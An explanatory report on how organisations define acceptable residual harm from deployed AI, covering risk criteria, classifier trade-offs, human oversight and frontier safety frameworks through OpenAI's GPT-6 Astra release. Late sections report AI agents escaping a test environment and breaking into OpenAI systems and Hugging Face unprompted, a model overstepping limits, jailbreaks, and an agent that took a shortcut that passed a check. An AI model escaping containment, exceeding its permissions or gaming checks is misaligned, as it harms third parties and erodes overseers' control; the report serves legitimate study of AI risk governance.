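# How organisations define acceptable residual harm from deployed AI and when humans must intervene

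## What does it mean to accept residual harm from an AI system?

Residual harm is the harm that an AI system causes despite its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, or limiting access. None of these measures prevents all harm. A chatbot can miss a user's warning of violence. An agent, which is an AI system that acts with tools such as a browser or a command line, can delete a folder that its user needed. An organisation that deploys such a system therefore accepts some harm, even if it has never written down how much.

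Aviation, nuclear power and workplace safety faced this problem long before AI did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Risk, residual risk and residual harm

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for drafters of product standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). The probability depends on how often anyone is exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether the damage can still be avoided or limited. For an agent that deletes files, these factors are how often it has permission to delete, how often it picks the wrong file, and whether a backup exists.

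Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Suppose an AI agent clears unused files from companies' shared drives and makes one million deletions a month. Without safeguards, one in every 1,000 deletions would remove a file that somebody still needs. The agent's developer adds an automated check that stops nine in ten of those mistakes. The inherent risk is one wrong deletion in 1,000, and the residual risk is one in 10,000. The severity of each wrong deletion is perhaps $200, the cost of recreating the file.

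Residual harm is the harm that actually occurs, for example 94 lost files in March and 108 in April. It can be counted only afterwards, and may differ from the residual risk, which somebody can estimate before launch. One bad month does not prove the estimate wrong, and a year without incident is little evidence about a failure that the developer expects once in fifty years. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has controlled a risk as well as the law demands, and that the only way to remove the risk entirely is to stop the activity.

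Residual risk also depends on whose safeguards are counted. The *residual risk* entry (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds more. The developer's figure for the file-clearing agent applies in full to a customer without backups, but keeping nightly backups brings a customer's residual risk far below it.

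ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. A product that is safe by this definition can still hurt someone, so ISO/IEC advise against using "safety" as a label and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Their definition of harm includes only injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and does not clearly cover a leaked password or an unfairly rejected job application. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for AI, includes harm to individuals, groups, organisations and society, and notes that the people harmed are not always the people using the system.

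### Four ways to say how much is acceptable

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much residual risk an organisation will tolerate. NIST does not prescribe one for AI and lets each organisation set its own level, subject to law and sector norms. Organisations can choose among four kinds of criterion.

A numerical limit is the plainest way to define acceptable residual harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the standard examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An outsider can check such a limit if someone can count or model the failures. The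 unit matters as much as the number, because a small risk per action can add up to a large risk per year. If an AI agent makes one wrong deletion in 10,000, an office for which it deletes 5,000 files a year has about a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one file it needed. Instead of such limits, developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards.

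The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard sets no numerical limit on risk. It requires a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The test comes from a British coal-mining case decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) illustrates it with two extremes: spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between those extremes, inspectors usually compare an employer's controls with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, in which case HSE compares the risk directly with the money, time and trouble of reducing it, though it concedes that no simple formula determines what is ALARP.

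An organisation can also compare its system with a baseline. European transport regulators apply a French principle, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use baselines such as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Such a comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what is already there, as opposed to absolute risk, the whole risk it poses. Its weakness is that the baseline can drift. If every developer allows its system to be a tenth riskier than the riskiest product on the market, ten successive releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each release passes its own test. A human baseline does not drift in this way, but NIST points out that it is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks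 differently from people.

The remaining approach is to weigh harm against benefits and accept the system if the benefits are larger. It resembles ALARP but places the burden of proof differently. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a precaution only if its benefits exceed its cost, while ALARP requires the precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefits. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit where uncertainty is high and some harms have no price, as is the case for much of AI.

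Here is how the file-clearing agent fares, with its single failure rate of one in 10,000.

| Criterion | What the rate is compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | A company rule of at most one wrong deletion in 100,000 | Reject |
| ALARP | A recovery bin that would prevent 90 of the 100 monthly losses for $30,000 | Add the bin first |
| Baseline: office staff | One wrong deletion in 5,000 | Accept |
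| Baseline: the agent's previous version | One wrong deletion in 20,000 | Reject |
| Benefits | $500,000 a month of staff time saved, against $20,000 of lost work | Accept |

ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis lead to different decisions about the recovery bin. The bin would cost $30,000 and save $18,000 of lost work, so cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But a cost of less than twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so under ALARP the developer would probably have to build it. The two baseline rows may be more troubling, since a company that picks its baseline after seeing the results can get whichever verdict it wants. The benefits row also adds up money regardless of whose it is, even though the company saves the staff time and whoever needed the file bears the loss.

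### Why a check's setting is a decision about harm

The failure rate in that example came from the automated check, which the developer could have set differently. Such a check is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It typically gives each action a score and blocks everything above a cut-off. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

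Lowering one usually raises the other because the scores overlap. Some harmless deletions look suspicious and some harmful ones look routine, so no cut-off separates them cleanly, and moving the line only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Of the agent's million monthly deletions, 1,000 are harmful. Three possible settings might give these results:

| Setting | Miss rate | Needed files lost | False positive rate | Harmless deletions blocked |
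|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 300 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Middle | 10% | 100 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Strict | 2% | 20 | 8% | 79,920 |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one saves 80 files and blocks about 70,000 more harmless deletions, or some 870 for every file saved. A developer that stays at the middle setting has decided that saving one file is not worth 870 needless interruptions. That may well be right for old slide decks, but it would be much harder to defend for patients' records. None of the three settings meets the earlier table's limit of ten lost files a month.

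Because harmful actions are rare here, anyone who reviews what the check blocks will mostly see harmless actions. About one blocked deletion in twelve is harmful at the middle setting, and about one in eighty at the strict setting.

Better information can reduce both errors at once. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on data about walking flies. One task is to label each moment of a leg's movement as planted or swinging. A simple rule counts the leg as planted below a speed of 20 millimetres a second and swinging above it. Noise in the raw speed signal can push a reading across this cut-off, so the signal needs smoothing first. Smoothing makes the two states easier to tell apart, which moving the cut-off cannot do. The lead researcher liked the rule because he could see it on the graph and check it.

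People who monitor AI systems can miss a real problem or intervene when nothing is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a research seminar on human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify intervening, and that threshold depends partly on the consequences the overseer would face for a mistake or an interruption. A productivity target that rewards quick acceptance raises the threshold, which makes intervention less likely.

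### Where a person can stand

A person can approve an AI system's action before it happens, watch while it happens, review it afterwards, or decide whether to deploy the system at all. Some laws now require human oversight for certain systems, but having a person present achieves little by itself. From their fieldwork in the fly laboratory and their reading of earlier research, Passi and Singh conclude that effective overseers need to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. One laboratory is limited evidence for a general rule, but Gaube and colleagues reach a similar list by a different route. They ask whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly, whether the overseer has the authority and skill to act, and whether any workable intervention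 exists.

Engineers call it a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent usually asks through a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, and waits. This arrangement gives the person the most power, because nothing happens without their approval, but it also takes the most time. At ten seconds each, approving the file-clearing agent's million deletions would occupy more than seventeen full-time staff, which would defeat most of the purpose of having an agent. Approval also fails if the person cannot tell from the prompt what the action will do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn of systems in which the human is there only to tick a box and the process is really automatic.

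With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches, ready to stop it. Some systems run too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, such as a car's fuel injection, which Manheim and Homewood give as an example. They also argue that live oversight of AI-written changes to a complex program means little when even the program's own developers often cannot foresee the effects of a change. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. People are also bad at long stretches of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note from research on older forms of automation.

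Reviewing an action afterwards removes the time pressure, but it is too late to prevent that particular harm. Depending on the action, the harm may still be reversible. Banks catch some frauds that they missed at the time soon enough to reverse the payment. Similarly, the recovery bin would let a reviewer restore a file that the file-clearing agent wrongly deleted, provided the reviewer finds the mistake within the bin's time limit. When an action can't be reversed, review mainly helps prevent the next failure.

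Reviewers also have trouble seeing what an agent did, often because there is too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking only the answer is quicker but can mislead. In the fly laboratory, an agent had to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and by luck the result fell within the permitted error. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

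The decision to deploy comes before all of this and recurs whenever the system or its use changes. The person who makes it does not see the system's individual actions. They need an honest estimate of the residual risk, a criterion to judge it by, and the authority to refuse, restrict or withdraw the system. NIST advises that where the risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the risk can be managed. Whoever decides to deploy also determines how well people in the other positions can do their jobs, by choosing which folders the agent may use, which actions need approval, what the logs record and how many hours reviewers get. Reviewers who get responsibility without the necessary time or authority become "moral crumple zones", an older phrase that Passi and Singh use for people better placed to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

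## How much catastrophic risk do AI developers say they will accept?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on catastrophic risk, often called frontier safety frameworks, and laws in California and the EU now require documents of this kind. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards before releasing the model, or in some cases before developing it further. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe the risk they will accept in words such as "low" or "acceptable", and none of them states what probability of catastrophe would be too high. xAI sets numerical limits, but they apply to test scores rather than to the probability of catastrophe.

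### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so it does not cover a deleted database.

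It centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep at least its present protections: classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
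| AI that can stand in for the few experts able to develop novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security against theft of the model |
| AI with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Publish what the models can and tend to do, how staff monitor them, and the level of risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
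| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and report the findings | A strong argument that no user, thief, insider or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's plan matches its recommendation less closely as models become more capable. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it lists projects and writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level" of AI that advanced. The recommendations are the closest the policy comes to a risk acceptance criterion, but Anthropic does not bind itself to them.

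Some of the plans are also less binding than they look. Anthropic keeps its detailed targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals on which it grades itself, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as met in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme.

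Anthropic's firmer obligations are procedural. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must give the residual risk from each threat, which it calls "remaining absolute risk", then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it and, if so, why. This is a benefit-weighing criterion, and Anthropic applies it itself while profiting from deployment.

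Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board.

Anthropic must follow extra steps when it relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what already exists. If it concludes that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because rivals' systems pose much of that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board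 and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, however little the model adds to existing risk. These are sensible protections against the accepted level of risk shifting over time, but they are weakened because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether a marginal argument has played a major role.

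### What Anthropic concluded in August 2026

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models in use up to 15 July, including a more capable one for internal use that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company rated the risk from every threat as low, but with less confidence than before. It later summarised its rating for AI sabotage as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" for Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. According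 to Webull, an investors' news feed, the report's overall conclusion is that Anthropic's models pass a "societal cost-benefit test".

For novel biological weapons, Anthropic went further and estimated probabilities, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it. Multiplying these gives a risk of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per group. For the world as a whole, Anthropic treated one in 50 per decade as the high end of estimates, with others as low as one in 20,000, which is the range that ten such groups would give.

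The high estimate of one in 50 per decade is about one in 500 a year. Anthropic estimated that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It expects a novel pathogen could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, so the high estimate implies an expected loss of about twice that sum every year. How much of this Claude would add is a separate and difficult question. But a regulator with a numerical limit would compare the estimate with that limit, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a number above which risk is no longer "low".

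Mowshowitz thinks the estimated odds of use, and especially of accidental release, are too low given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. He still accepts "low" as a reasonable verdict for now.

He argues that Anthropic cannot judge the benefits objectively. Anthropic counts among them its handling of an earlier model with strong hacking abilities, its support for some safety laws, its research on model character, and the risk information it publishes. Much of this is valuable only compared with an industry led by less careful companies. So Anthropic can count an argument about rivals as a benefit, which does not seem to trigger the extra approval that the policy requires for arguments about marginal risk.

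An estimate of residual risk also holds only if the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic disclosed that for almost a year it had run traffic from outside contractors without its biological classifiers, because the traffic carried a flag meant for internal use. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The company worried most that it might have made similar mistakes it had not yet found, and Mowshowitz shares that worry.

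Outside reviewers have only partly endorsed the reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that catastrophic risk was low. But its wider study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. On sabotage, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing.

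### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. One that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help is Critical. High models need safeguards before deployment. Critical models also need them during development, because they could do harm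 from inside the company.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for this and no rule for calculating one. Under ALARP, an inspector at least has two quantities to compare, whereas OpenAI's wording doesn't specify what the remaining risk should be compared with.

The answer comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. It makes a recommendation after considering how capable the model is, how the harm could occur, how well the safeguards performed in tests, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision. The meaning of the phrase now matters in practice because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity.

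The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

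That last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would slow one but not stop it, because it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's. If the rival's are poor, OpenAI could weaken its own a long way and still comply. Preventing that depends mostly on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether a release meets it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

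The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse in weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model goes on general release. Google DeepMind applies the same review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

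The residual risk is therefore acceptable when the responsible body accepts the safety case. This means somebody has to write the reasoning down, and the safety case can include numbers, but the framework does not require any particular number. Google DeepMind has also recommended its security levels to the whole field, arguing that one developer's protections achieve much less if others leave similar models unguarded.

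Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from harmful outcomes and assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company stops development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the outcome, Meta holds back release until safeguards reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development depend on marginal risk, so a model that merely equals one already available to everybody cannot meet it, even if both are dangerous.

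xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025, is the exception on numbers. To deploy a model, xAI requires that it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models state things they do not believe when put under pressure.

An outsider with the same questions could check these limits, unlike the standard "sufficiently minimize". But the limits cover only how often a safeguard fails in a test. If each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. The resulting harm would depend on how many people tried, what they learned and what they could do with it, which the limits don't measure. A dishonesty rate of just under one half is also a very lenient limit.

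### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter than any of these. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. This commitment was based on absolute risk, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

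Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons in its announcement of that version. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels called for, and the research institute RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the highest levels in a way that was easy to comply with, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

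These rest on an argument about collective action. The total risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint reduces it only if others do not take its place. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

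This is a serious argument, but it depends on rivals behaving in much the same way whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic's own Risk Report lists ways in which the company speeds them up, so it cannot treat their progress as entirely independent of its own actions. Other developers train their models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own development, and Anthropic's research spreads. Anthropic's success also attracts investment to the field.

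The argument is weaker still for the company with the most capable model. A marginal comparison needs a rival system that already poses the risk, and no such system exists for the leader, so its marginal risk is nearly the same as its absolute risk. Thieves who took its model would gain something they could not get elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was probably in this position in August 2026, with Model 2.

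Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on timing. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in advance, conceding in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careless rivals overtake a company that has paused, "has not yet arisen". Under OpenAI's clause, at least on paper, the full requirement stands until a rival has actually released a dangerous model.

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. Its log of changes for October 2024 had described the policy as containing a "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Such a commitment is meant to hold even when keeping it is expensive. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they decide a particular case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He now expects Anthropic and its competitors to amend a threshold if a model crosses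 it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is plainly dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, so his complaint is less about their present judgement than about the purpose of written rules.

Anthropic's main reply is that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and that it is more honest to separate what it can do alone from what it can only recommend. This answers a charge of deception, but it is less reassuring to anyone who relied on the pause if the company uses its right to revise the policy to remove the most burdensome part.

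The other reply is that Anthropic still makes conditional promises to delay. If it is about to develop a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

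These promises cover the two easier cases, in which Anthropic would lose little by pausing or everyone is already being careful. The harder case is a close race against at least one careless rival. The old promise would have applied in that case, but the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop.

### The delay and pause of November 2026

The first real test came within a year, on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met its automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Investors had already read that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as the Associated Press reported in October in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include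 Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time until January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as letting safety measures keep up with development. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

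The policy does not seem to have required Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI had comparable models on the market, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was near, and it had not claimed that all its competitors were safe. It slowed down anyway, at some commercial cost, which counts against the suspicion that the company would never hold anything back without a binding promise.

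But it was a small test. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic decides when both measures end. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

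The episode also complicates the case against acting alone. In February Anthropic had argued that a developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. In November it held back on its own, evidently judging that it could wait six weeks without losing its place. So a developer has some room to hold back alone, and the disagreement is about how much. Neither the policy nor the announcement gives a level of risk at which the company would have waited six months.

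### Do capability thresholds measure risk at all?

The main objection to all these policies is that they base capability thresholds on what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. A model offered to a hundred vetted laboratories poses very different risks from the same model offered to a hundred million anonymous users. A threshold determines when the company should strengthen its safeguards, but not how much harm may get through them afterwards.

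Developers have a reasonable defence for not setting a precise limit, because the risk is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often engines fail because engines have failed many times, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to work out a rate. In the estimates for novel pathogens, the top of the range is 400 times the bottom. A company can at least test a model's abilities before release.

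Thresholds have not been easy to measure either, as Anthropic found with automated research. Its threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic must compare the pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

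Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In August it reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the same report. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The day before the November filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model that this particular model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

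Nobody derived the threshold of 2 from a level of harm, and it is hard to believe that the difference between 1.97 and 2 separates acceptable from unacceptable danger. The threshold works better as a trigger for precautions, since meeting it commits Anthropic to more security research, fuller logs and, for heavily redacted reports on such models, an outside review. Such a trigger is useful even if it is set at a somewhat arbitrary point, but it doesn't establish what level of risk the company should accept once the threshold is met.

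The most detailed assessment of the policies supports the objection. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52 per cent. Almost no company set a quantitative risk tolerance, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had yet thought of.

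The scores assess written policies, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or badly despite good habits. They also depend on the assessors' judgement and on the premise that AI should resemble older industries. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, which removed a promise to pause and added regular statements of remaining risk. Even so, the 52 per cent figure means that much of what SaferAI looks for is absent from the whole industry, so companies could not acquire it by copying each other.

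SaferAI would have developers work in the opposite order, first stating the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate, then deriving from that the capability thresholds and how well the safeguards must perform. If Anthropic, for example, set a limit of one in 1,000 per decade for novel pathogens, the low end of its estimated range would be well within the limit, but the high end would be 20 times the limit. Anthropic would then have to narrow the range, strengthen its safeguards until even the high estimate met the limit, or say openly that it was going ahead on the basis of the low estimate.

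## How did OpenAI justify releasing a model at its highest risk level?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two risk levels. Its Preparedness Framework allowed the release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with the model and which covers its tests, risks and safeguards. In most of the tests, Astra was harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and followed its instructions more closely, but the evidence is much less informative about how much risk remains.

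### From the July incident to the September release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research, a safety research group that investigated the incident with METR, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and they were mostly looking for answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reports a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

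An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the break-in, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Astra was not involved. The OpenAI alert that led staff to the activity came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for success. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, including during training. Many of the paused activities and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold on 18 August, according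 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders had made the decision using an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary to avoid releasing details that could help attackers.

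Under the framework, a warning about capability stopped some work and delayed the release. It is less clear what evidence would have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra at all.

### Two routes to severe harm

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. People could misuse it, for example to build a self-spreading attack on widely used software or to break into the financial system. Astra could also attack a system or get round security controls without being asked to, as the agents did in July. Most of the safeguards address one of these risks.

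| Safeguard | Risk it is meant to limit | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Misuse | Some jailbreaks still work on the model alone |
| Classifiers that block dangerous answers | Misuse | Testers found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |
| Stricter refusals, suspensions and bans for risky accounts | Misuse | A user can spread harmless-looking steps over several accounts |
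| Strongest cyber functions for vetted users only | Misuse | An attacker may take over a vetted account |
| Training to respect limits | Unauthorised action | Astra still sometimes oversteps them |
| Monitoring of tool use | Unauthorised action | Harm can occur before the monitor reacts |
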